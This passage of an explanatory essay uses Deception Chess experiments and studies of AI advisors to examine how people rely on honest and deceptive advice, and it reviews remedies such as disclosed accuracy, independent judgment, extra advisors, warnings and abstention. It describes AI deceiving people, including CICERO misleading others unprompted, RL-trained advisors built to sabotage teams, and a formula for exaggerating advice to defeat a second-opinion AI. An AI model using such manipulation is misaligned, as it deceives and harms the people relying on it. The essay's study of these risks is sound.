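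Honest advice also looked suspicious. On move 30, Zane recommended giving up a pawn to reach a simpler, winning endgame, and nobody trusted the sacrifice. Alex won anyway, because the computer had started making simple mistakes around move 26. Aphyer thought another 15 moves might have been enough to sabotage Alex.

Near the end, Adam admitted to being a liar, so Alex had to decide between Zane and Aphyer. He put 70% on Aphyer being the honest one, but it was Zane. Aphyer also recalled a move on which the other two advisors had recommended the same thing. Aphyer called their recommendation fine but mentioned an alternative, and Alex played the alternative without further discussion.

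A lying advisor can also find it hard to back down from bad advice. Adam kept recommending a king move that everyone else thought was terrible. Posting later as AdamYedidia, he explained that he felt unable to change his recommendation because an honest advisor would not be persuaded by two people they knew to be liars. Another forum member replied that an honest advisor could stand by the recommendation and still name an acceptable second choice.

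### The second game

The second player, Max, was new to chess. His three advisors, Conor, Blake and Henri, were all rated about 1900 on Chess.com, and only Conor was honest. The opponent was Komodo 10, a weaker program with an official rating of 1400, which the organizer considered inflated.

Max had trouble with chess notation from the start. His second move may have resulted from a misunderstanding, and on move 15 he advanced a different pawn from the one his advisors suggested. He sometimes took Conor's advice and sometimes the liars'. On move 17, for example, Conor strongly recommended exchanging queens, but Max followed Blake and Henri and moved a knight instead.

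By move 22, Max's knight could capture a rook in the corner, on a1. Blake told him to take it. Conor insisted that this was a horrible blunder, but the group was short of time and Max took the rook immediately. The computer captured his queen on the next move and delivered checkmate on move 34.

White could refute this blunder in one move. White's queen was already attacking Max's, so he could have seen the problem by checking which of his pieces White could take. The trap was much simpler than the ones Miller and colleagues had imagined, and it worked on a hurried beginner even though an honest expert was warning against it.

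Max said afterwards that he had been sure Blake was lying. If he already believed this on move 22, he lost by following someone he distrusted. But he may have become sure only when he saw the result. He hadn't realized there were two liars, and when the organizer told him, he correctly identified Henri as the other with 90% confidence.

The two games illustrate the difference between trust and reliance. Alex won despite trusting the wrong advisor, while Max identified both liars, at least in hindsight, but still lost.

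### Is judging a move easier than finding one?

Alex focused on whether each recommended move was good, rather than on who was lying. He took agreement among all three advisors as a strong signal and avoided risky positions. He could see that many of the recommended moves were good even though he wouldn't have thought of them himself, and concluded that judging moves is much easier than finding them. Some plans for using powerful AI safely likewise depend on people being able to check work they couldn't have done themselves.

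Alex's experience supports this for moves that a player of his strength can understand. A hostile advisor, however, can look for the exceptions. If a player correctly judges 90% of bad moves, a random bad move will fool them 10% of the time, but an advisor that can predict the player's judgement will recommend only the bad moves that fool them.

An advisor can also mislead a player without making a false comparison. Chris Land, a chess master, observed that players often choose a weak move because the strong one never occurs to them. When Land offered students three moves and asked which was best, they compared the three and missed a fourth that gave immediate checkmate. An advisor could exploit this by recommending a weak move over even weaker ones, so that the player judges the moves correctly and still plays badly. Land also warned that almost any human advice, even if honest, can look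 deceptive when the opponent is strong.

*AI debate*, a test Richard Willis posted on LessWrong in November 2023, gives a less favorable picture of judgement than Alex's win does. Willis wrote arguments for two imaginary AIs, one truthful and one deceptive, and readers chose between the moves the AIs recommended.

In the first position, three readers who explained their choice, including one rated 2100, all picked the deceptive AI's move, which was only slightly weaker than the truthful AI's. One of them had first preferred the truthful AI's idea but switched because that AI's analysis became too long to follow and so seemed deceptive. This is a rare example of people choosing between a better advisor and a slightly worse one, though three volunteers and one position are very little evidence.

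In the second position, readers could question both AIs. One reader asked about several lines of play and pretended to have rejected both recommendations to see how the AIs would react. This reader ended up 75% confident in the deceptive AI and played its move. An engine evaluated that move at −2 pawns and the truthful AI's move at +2, which the Lichess formula converts to winning chances of 32% and 68%. Two moves the reader had mentioned as part of the bluff would have kept the game level, so ignoring both AIs and playing either one would have been better than following the deceptive AI.

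The reader's mistake was believing the deceptive AI's claim that Black could not safely capture a certain pawn. The reader had used the truthful AI to check other replies but never asked about that capture. Even with an engine's help afterwards, the reader couldn't see why Black was winning six moves later. Questioning a second advisor helps only if the player asks about the right move, and a skilled liar will draw attention to other moves.

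### The skill gap, the clock and the confusion

The skill gap was larger in the second game, and Max could follow only one or two moves ahead, so the advisors mostly had to appeal to general principles. Conor found it harder to justify good moves this way than the liars did to justify bad ones. One forum member concluded that debate between AIs will not protect people once the gap is large, because both sides can cite plausible principles while the right answer depends on details that the person can't check.

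Lack of time seems to have caused the final blunder, but both games had the same three-hour limit and neither used all of it. Max probably needed more time because he was a beginner, so the effects of time pressure and the skill gap can't be separated. Time pressure and a skill gap may generally go together, since the less someone knows, the longer it takes to explain why a move is bad.

Forum members disagreed about whether Max's trouble with notation should count. The organizer listed it among the confounders, along with the short time limit. A critic replied that such an experiment should include a confused person in a hurry, because people who take advice on difficult matters are often confused, and good advisors have to anticipate this. Another member answered that a beginner who keeps mixing up the notation would lose even with three honest advisors, and that nobody would give an important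 technical task to someone who didn't know the basics. The critic suspected that people may not know the basics of making very powerful AI safe either.

The critic is right that confusion is part of the problem in general, but it makes this game harder to interpret. A beginner playing with three honest advisors would have been a useful comparison. If that beginner usually won, deception would explain most of Max's loss. Max's fatal move was the one Blake recommended, so that move, at least, was not a notation error.

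### Testing advisors by playing on

Several people objected that chess allows a test that many real decisions don't. If two advisors disagree about a move, the player can ask them to play the position out against each other and see which one wins. A hostile advisor can win these test games only by playing good moves, so with enough time the player gets good moves whichever advisor wins. Shoresh and Loewenstein's best manager chose between its engines' recommendations in a similar way.

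The organizer ruled out such test games because the experiment was meant to represent decisions that people can't rehearse, such as whether to use a plan for controlling a powerful AI. But the rule is hard to enforce because advisors who debate moves are already playing out a game in words. For example, one may argue that a rook move loses a piece, and another may answer that a queen move then wins. One proposed solution was to allow each advisor one recommendation and one reply to a question.

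How much this objection matters depends on the decision. A programmer can often test two proposed solutions before choosing, but a patient can't try an operation and then choose again. Even in chess, testing takes time that Max didn't have.

### What two games can show

One win and one loss are compatible with almost any chance of success. Even if that chance were the same in every game, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 99%. The two games also differed in the player, the advisors, the opponent and the skill gap, so they aren't really two trials of the same experiment.

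The advisors were also inexperienced at deception. Aphyer waited too long to mislead the player and misjudged the key position, and thought the game was weak evidence of what a superhuman AI could do. A stronger hostile advisor wouldn't accidentally save the player, but it might also have more trouble passing for an ordinary advisor. Aphyer guessed that deceiving people in conversation could be one of the last skills at which AI overtakes humans.

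Zane organized no further games. Land later suggested a shorter variant in which advisors discuss the quality of single moves and the player soon learns the correct answer, which would produce more evidence per hour. A forum member suggested automating the original experiment by giving language models access to chess engines of different strengths. This would make hundreds of games possible, but it would measure how well language models resist deception, which may differ from how well people do.

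### AI advisors with aims of their own

Researchers have since built AI advisors designed to do harm, though not in chess. *Learning to Lie* (2025) describes an AI assistant trained by reinforcement learning to make human-AI teams perform worse. The researchers found that this attack could damage the teams' performance but believed its limitations would make it largely ineffective in real situations.

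*When AI Persuades* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI either gives the right answer with a valid explanation or defends a wrong answer in the same format. It counts an attack as successful if people say they trust the wrong answer. The Deception Chess games suggest that this measure may not show whether the advice does harm.

An advisor may also mislead people without being told to. *Four Bridges* (2026) cites CICERO, an AI that played Diplomacy at a human level and acted deceptively although its developers had trained it to be honest. In the *Four Bridges* game, several language models talk freely, and one has private information about their surroundings. None is assigned a deceptive role, so the game can measure how often models mislead one another unprompted.

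People can be hard for an AI to fool when they expect betrayal. In a 2026 online test, 605 people played against language models in So Long Sucker, a game that nobody can win without betraying an ally. The people won 88.4% of the time. But these models were open rivals rather than advisors, and newer models are more capable.

Hostility is also an extreme case. An advisor's goal may differ only slightly from the decision-maker's, such as a larger purchase or a more cautious forecast. Miller and colleagues suggested studying this in chess with an advisor whose only aim is to get the opponent's queen captured at some point. Much of its advice would be sound, and it would go wrong only when capturing the queen and winning required different moves.

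*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) analyzes this kind of advisor when it has a rival. A decision-maker has to estimate a number and starts with a guess *m*. The advisor recommends *S* to bring the final estimate as close as possible to its own target *r*. With probability *p*, the decision-maker also consults a personal AI, which recommends *P*. The advisor can predict *P* but not whether the decision-maker will consult the AI.

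The decision-maker takes both recommendations as honest and averages them with the guess. If the guess has a weight of 1, the advisor a weight of *a* and the personal AI a weight of *b*, the final estimate after consulting both is

(*m* + *aS* + *bP*) / (1 + *a* + *b*).

Liu and Sinchaisri prove that the advisor's best recommendation is

*S* = *r* + (*r* − *m*)/*a* + Δ(*r* − *P*),

where, with *t* = *b*/(1 + *a*),

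Δ = (1 + 1/*a*) × *pt* / [(1 − *p*)(1 + *t*)² + *p*].

The second term compensates for the decision-maker's own guess, and the third pushes in the opposite direction from the personal AI. For example, suppose the guess and the personal AI's recommendation are both 100, the advisor wants the final estimate to be 120, and all three have equal weight.

| Chance of consulting the personal AI | Advisor recommends | Final estimate without the personal AI | Final estimate with the personal AI |
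|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 140 | 120 | – |
| 50% | 146 | 123 | 115 |
| 100% | 160 | – | 120 |

A second opinion from the personal AI doesn't protect the decision-maker here if the misleading advisor can predict that they will always ask for one. The advisor exaggerates more to offset it and still gets exactly the result it aims for. It misses that result only when it can't predict whether the decision-maker will ask.

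The model assumes that the decision-maker never becomes suspicious, even when one recommendation is 160 and the other 100. It also applies less directly to chess moves, which a player can't average. But a chess advisor could exaggerate its evaluation of a move, and a player who compares the two advisors' evaluations might be manipulated in the same way.

Distorted advice can make people's forecasts more accurate if the advisor is designed for that purpose. In an online forecasting game with 69 participants, Liu and Sinchaisri tested a rule that made one advisor offset the personal AI's errors. If the right answer was 100 and the personal AI recommended 90, for instance, the other advisor would recommend 110. People's final forecasts had a lower average error than with unadjusted advice. Some error remained because the rule assumed that participants would ignore their own first judgement,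 but in rounds with two AI advisors they gave it about a third of the weight.

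## Ways of using advice that reduce the damage

A chess player who can't retrain either engine can still learn more about both, change when they look at the advice, or combine it with other opinions. A designer can also change what an engine shows. Researchers have tested most of these remedies with one advisor, so their value to someone with two similar advisors is partly inferred.

### Publishing each advisor's accuracy

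People without feedback can't work out which advisor is better, but someone who has measured the advisors can tell them. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested this with lie detection. Participants read transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two of them were lying. Participants earned money for picking the truthful one, and a random guess was right a third of the time.

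GPT-4 had picked the right contestant in 56% of 132 transcripts. The researchers drew sets of five transcripts to create an inferior advisor that was right 20% of the time, an average one (40%) and a superior one (60%). Each participant guessed on one set, then saw the AI's guesses one at a time and could keep or change each answer. Only some participants learned how accurate their advisor was.

| Advisor | Final answers when accuracy was hidden | Final answers when accuracy was disclosed |
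|---|---|---|
| Inferior (20%) | Worse than participants' own | No such drop |
| Average (40%) | Slightly worse, possibly by chance | No better than participants' own |
| Superior (60%) | Better than participants' own | Better than participants' own |

Knowing the advisors' accuracy hardly changed how much participants relied on the superior advisor, but made them rely much less on the other two. Bhattacharya and colleagues also asked people how accurate they expected the AI to be, and concluded that the undue reliance came entirely from overestimates of its accuracy, which disclosure corrected.

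A player who expects a chess engine to be nearly perfect will learn little from a label that reads "98%". The participants in Kovach and colleagues' study, described earlier, hardly changed their behavior when they learned their AI's accuracy. Two labels side by side could be more useful, because the player only has to see which number is higher. The labels could also show the share of games in which each engine blunders. "Blunders in 55% of games" next to "blunders in 33% of games" is probably harder to overlook than "98%" next to "99%", though this is a guess.

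The main drawback is the work of measuring error rates. Telling A from B takes about 2,300 moves from each engine and a stronger engine to grade them, but a publisher has to do this only once for all players. Publishing an error rate also doesn't protect players against bad intentions, because the hostile advisor that blundered on 0.3% of moves, always at the worst moment, would have a lower published rate than A.

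### Deciding first and combining afterwards

Even people who know an advisor's overall accuracy have trouble telling its good recommendations from its bad ones. Berger and colleagues propose a procedure that doesn't require them to make this distinction. A person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides the case, also without advice from the AI. The result is the majority answer of two people and one AI, but the second person judges only the disputed cases.

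The researchers tested this on the ten datasets described earlier. They took answers from people who had worked without AI, combined them in every possible pair, and compared the results with those of people who had received AI advice. The procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled estimate of 4.45 points. However, no real teams worked this way, and a second person who knew that every case they received was disputed might judge differently.

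The two methods differ in how they settle disagreements between the first person and the AI.

| Disagreements | Share of all cases | Right answer when the person sees AI advice | Right answer when a second person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI is wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

The second person accepts far more of the AI's errors than someone defending their own answer. The procedure still produces more right answers overall because the AI is right in most disagreements. In 100 cases, the procedure gains about eight right answers in the first row and loses about four in the second.

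Averaged over the datasets, however, the procedure did only about as well as always following the AI. In 100 cases there are about 34 disagreements, and the second person settles about 21 of them correctly, the same number as someone who always took the AI's side. The procedure did better than people who tried to judge the advice.

Which of the two is better depends on how good the people are. If each person is right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, the procedure is right with probability

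*h*² + 2*h*(1 − *h*)*a*.

This is higher than *a* only if

*a*/(1 − *a*) < [*h*/(1 − *h*)]².

With two people who are each right 70% of the time, the procedure is therefore more accurate than any AI that is right less than about 84% of the time. In the dataset on the tone of book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, and the formula gives 95% for the procedure. In the dataset on fake hotel reviews, people were right only 51% of the time and the AI 87%. The formula gives 69% for the procedure, so following the AI alone would be much better.

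The drawback is that the procedure takes a second person's time, in 22% of cases in one dataset and 49% in another. Its accuracy also depends heavily on that person's skill. When the first person was among the weakest third, the procedure was 17 points more accurate than AI advice if the second person came from the strongest third, but about one point less accurate if the second person also came from the weakest third. Berger and colleagues suggest saving scarce experts, such as senior doctors, for the disputed cases.

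Deciding before seeing the advice can backfire if the same person then has to settle any disagreement. Chess players in the experiment by Bouacida and colleagues did this and kept too many of their own answers.

### How much there is to gain by combining

Combining opinions helps only if the people and the AI make mistakes on different questions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) measured how often that happens. They gave 1,886 questions to GPT-5-mini, a small language model, and to more than 420 non-experts. The questions tested general and scientific knowledge, fact-checking, understanding long texts and detecting deception.

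On the 952 questions in the main test, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The best way of choosing between them, based on how confident each was, was right 69.3% of the time. The study was far too small to show that this gain of 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone was real.

The AI was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of questions, so choosing perfectly between them could have raised accuracy by at most about 9 points over the AI alone. The AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions these were, because it was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the questions about deception, its confidence did not predict its accuracy at all.

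Xu and colleagues also tried showing participants the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, for the questions on which it was least confident. This raised participants' accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on those it had answered wrongly, though the smaller rise could have been chance. Participants tended to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

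If a screen shows moves from two engines and B's move always appears first, more players may follow B for that reason alone. Randomizing the order would prevent this, as long as each engine keeps its name so players can still tell them apart.

In another respect, two engines are a more promising team than the people and the AI in this study. If the engines in the running example err independently, B avoids 98% of A's blunders, so always choosing the better advice would prevent almost all of them.

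### Adding more advisors

When the player's two advisors disagree, a third can break the tie. According to Condorcet's jury theorem (1785), a group's majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that each member is right more often than not and their errors are independent. If such advisors are each right 70% of the time, the majority vote of three is right 78% of the time, and that of five is right 84% of the time.

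*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested whether people benefit in the same way. Its 348 participants each made 50 yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a person earned over $50,000 a year or whether a speed dater wanted to meet a partner again. Their first answers were right 64% of the time. They then saw the predictions and explanations of one, three or five AIs, each right on 70% of the questions, and gave a final answer.

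In two of the three tasks, people were more accurate with three AIs than with one. In the task about income, average accuracy was 70.6% with one AI and 73.7% with three. Accuracy did not reliably differ in the third task, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. Five AIs were not reliably better than one in any task. Giving the three AIs human faces, names and a conversational tone did not change accuracy.

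The arithmetic of votes explains part of this. If each AI is right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, the odds that the majority is right are

[*p*/(1 − *p*)]^*m*,

where *m* is the majority's lead in votes. For AIs that are right 70% of the time, this gives the following.

| Vote | Lead | Chance that the majority is right | How often this vote occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI | 1 | 70% | Always |
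| 2–1 | 1 | 70% | 63% of questions with three AIs |
| 3–0 | 3 | 93% | 37% |
| 3–2 | 1 | 70% | 44% of questions with five AIs |
| 4–1 | 3 | 93% | 39% |
| 5–0 | 5 | 99% | 17% |

A 3–2 vote is no more useful than one AI's opinion, although people have to read five explanations. Participants' accuracy improved after 4–1 votes in all three tasks but not after 3–2 votes in any task. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the lack of improvement after 3–2 votes to confusion and overload. Based on the table, another, simpler reason may be that a 3–2 vote contains little information.

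In the income task with three AIs, participants who initially disagreed with the majority switched to its answer 84% of the time when the AIs were unanimous and 44% of the time when one dissented. When the participant was initially right and the majority was wrong, participants kept their answer 21% of the time if the AIs were unanimous and 60% of the time if one dissented. Tsuchiya and Baba warn that someone could exploit this by running many copies of an AI to create an artificial majority.

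Large panels have the opposite problem, because they are rarely unanimous even when they are very reliable. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often a user sees at least two advisors on each side. For *K* independent advisors, with *q* = 1 − *p*, the probability is

1 − *p*^(*K*−1) (*Kq* + *p*) − *q*^(*K*−1) (*Kp* + *q*).

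With 20 advisors who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right on more than 99.999% of questions, yet at least two advisors disagree with the rest on 61% of them. A user who takes every such split as a sign that the panel is unreliable would therefore distrust a very good panel. If the advisors are each right less than 80% of the time, a large enough panel is split this way more often than its majority is right. At 70%, this happens with 14 or more advisors. Sasahara and colleagues recommend telling users how much disagreement to expect, but their results are mathematical, and they did not test how people respond.

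The gains from a larger panel depend heavily on the advisors' errors being independent. Suppose the chess player adds a third engine, C, which is as good as B, and plays whatever move at least two engines recommend. If the three err independently, two or more err on 0.08% of moves. The player then blunders in about 3% of games, compared with 33% for someone who always follows A.

If the three engines share a method of searching, and on 0.5% of moves they all miss the same long sacrifice, the majority is now wrong on 0.54% of moves and the player blunders in 19% of games, even though each engine's error rate is still 1% or 2%. Agreement is also weaker evidence that a move is sound, because these engines all blunder together once in 200 moves, compared with about once in 250,000 for independent engines. If all three are copies of one engine, the majority is no better than a single copy.

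A player can't tell from the votes on one move whether the engines are both right or both wrong, but how often they disagree over many moves may offer a clue. Sasahara and colleagues point out that advisors may be sharing errors if they disagree less often than their accuracy would predict, once differences in difficulty and skill are taken into account. In the running example, A and B would disagree on about 3% of moves if they erred independently but on only 2% if they shared this blind spot. Real engines also disagree about moves of equal value, so a player would find this test hard to use.

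### Warnings that don't name a move

An advisor can counteract complacency by pointing out when a decision is critical and leaving the choice to the player.

Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared such warnings with ordinary recommendations in an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. The participants played full games. In some games, an AI showed them the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it alerted them to such moments without suggesting a move, and in the rest it gave no help.

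Naming the move and giving a warning were both better than no help. When the AI named the move, players chose better moves at the critical moments, but they made more mistakes on the moves that followed, took longer over them and struggled to regain their rhythm. Warnings improved the critical move by less, but they made players think harder, and players also did better on the moves after it.

Poulidis and colleagues call the drop after a named move the "uncharted waters" effect. A strong engine's move can lead to a position the player would not have chosen and doesn't understand. The same problem arose in the team chess described earlier. The problem matters less to a player who has an engine's advice on every move, because they never have to continue alone.

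Just warning expert players that a position was critical gave them over 70% of the benefit of being told which move to play. Weaker players got less from warnings. A beginner who knows that a position is critical may still not know what to play. Warnings also take time to act on, so Poulidis and colleagues recommend telling people what to do in emergencies such as an imminent collision between aircraft.

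The AI in this experiment was highly accurate, so the results don't show how much warnings help when an advisor is sometimes wrong. In principle, warnings should limit the damage because they don't give the player a bad move to copy. But a weak engine is likely to miss some of the positions that most need a warning. If B blunders because it missed a sacrifice, it probably won't flag the position as dangerous either. A hostile advisor could also withhold warnings on purpose.

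### Letting the advisor abstain

An advisor can also withhold its recommendation when it is likely to be wrong. Designers often assume that people will then decide as they would have without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states.

The clinicians read about real patients with acute respiratory failure, a severe breathing problem. Pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease called COPD can each cause it, alone or together, and each has its own treatment. Every clinician worked through three cases without AI and then six with it. In three of those six, at least one of the AI's three predictions was potentially harmful. One group saw every prediction, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the potentially harmful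 ones.

The results below cover only the conditions for which the AI's prediction was harmful or withheld.

| | No AI | AI that shows everything | AI that abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong predictions clearly reduced accuracy. When the AI abstained, accuracy was not significantly lower than without AI, and clinicians no longer gave extra unneeded treatments. But they missed as many needed treatments as clinicians who saw the wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues note that a missed treatment may be the more harmful error for these patients.

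When the AI gave no prediction for a disease, the clinicians may have taken this as a sign that the patient didn't have it. Everyone in the abstention group had confirmed beforehand that the abstention message didn't mean this, but they may not have kept it in mind. The predictions shown for other diseases may also have drawn attention away from the one without a prediction. With abstention, clinicians who had used such tools at work recovered all the accuracy they had lost, while the others recovered only 3 of the 12 points they had lost. Jabbour and colleagues did not test these differences for significance, and the experienced group also contained more physicians.

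The researchers used the right diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction the AI made, along with a few right ones. In real use the right diagnosis isn't known, so a system has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that a model's confidence can be a poor basis for that estimate.

Abstention should do less harm when there is another advisor, because the player can follow A when B abstains instead of deciding alone. Suppose B abstains on 5% of moves, and the player follows A on those and B on the rest. This is better than always following A only if B abstains on more than about 53% of the moves where it would otherwise blunder.

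### A player with two engines

These remedies are easiest to apply when the player knows which engine is A. The player should then follow A in nearly every disagreement, because the odds are about 2 to 1 that A is right. If the player's own preferred move is right 60% of the time, the odds in its favor are 1.5 to 1, which isn't enough to overrule A.

If a second player of the same strength independently prefers B's move too, their combined odds are 2.25 to 1, just enough to justify overruling A. But overruling A only in such cases raises the share of correct choices from 67% to 68%, a very small gain for a second person's time. A player who sees that A's move lets the opponent take the queen for nothing has far better evidence than a general preference and should reject the move.

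A player who doesn't know which engine is more trustworthy has to check their advice. When the engines agree, the player can usually play the move at once and save the time for positions where they disagree. How much this helps depends on how well the player judges those disagreements.

| Disagreements judged correctly | Games with at least one blunder |
|---|---|
| 50% | 45% |
| 60% | 38% |
| 67% | 33% |
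| 80% | 22% |
| 90% | 12% |

Careful checking beats following the better engine, A, only if the player judges more than two thirds of disagreements correctly. A player who judges fewer correctly would do better to find out which engine is A and follow it. The table is based on the same simplifying assumptions as the running example.

Extra time may bring a player above two thirds. Howard (2024), in *A Check for Rational Inattention*, used millions of online chess moves to compare how much thinking longer about a move helped players with how much it hurt them later in the game. Strong players balanced the two, while weak players spent too long on some moves and had too little time left for later ones. *Adaptive decision making in the wild* likewise reports that winners understand better than their opponents when and how to use their limited resources, even when the two are equally skilled.

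If a player has an hour for 40 moves and plays 35 of them in 15 seconds each, they have about ten minutes for each of the other five. Real engines, like Althöfer's two computers, disagree on many more than five moves in 40, so the player needs a way to choose the five. One way is to have both engines evaluate both suggested moves, and to stop and look for the reason only if either engine rates one of the moves as losing.

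Checking disagreements also gives some protection against a hostile engine. If the other engine is honest and detects the danger, the hostile one can do harm only by recommending a different move, which the player will then examine. A few minutes of checking might have saved Max's queen in the second Deception Chess game.

This method misses blunders that the engines share, because the player checks only the moves on which they disagree. If both engines overlook the same sacrifice on 0.5% of moves, they will agree on a blunder in 18% of games. The player should therefore spend some of the saved time on critical positions where the engines agree, for example when the player's king is exposed or when one move appears far better than all the others.

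After each game, the player can use a much stronger engine to check the advisors' disagreements and record which advisor was right, feedback that the game itself doesn't provide. In the running example, about 57 games are usually enough to identify A as the better advisor, and the player can then follow A by default.
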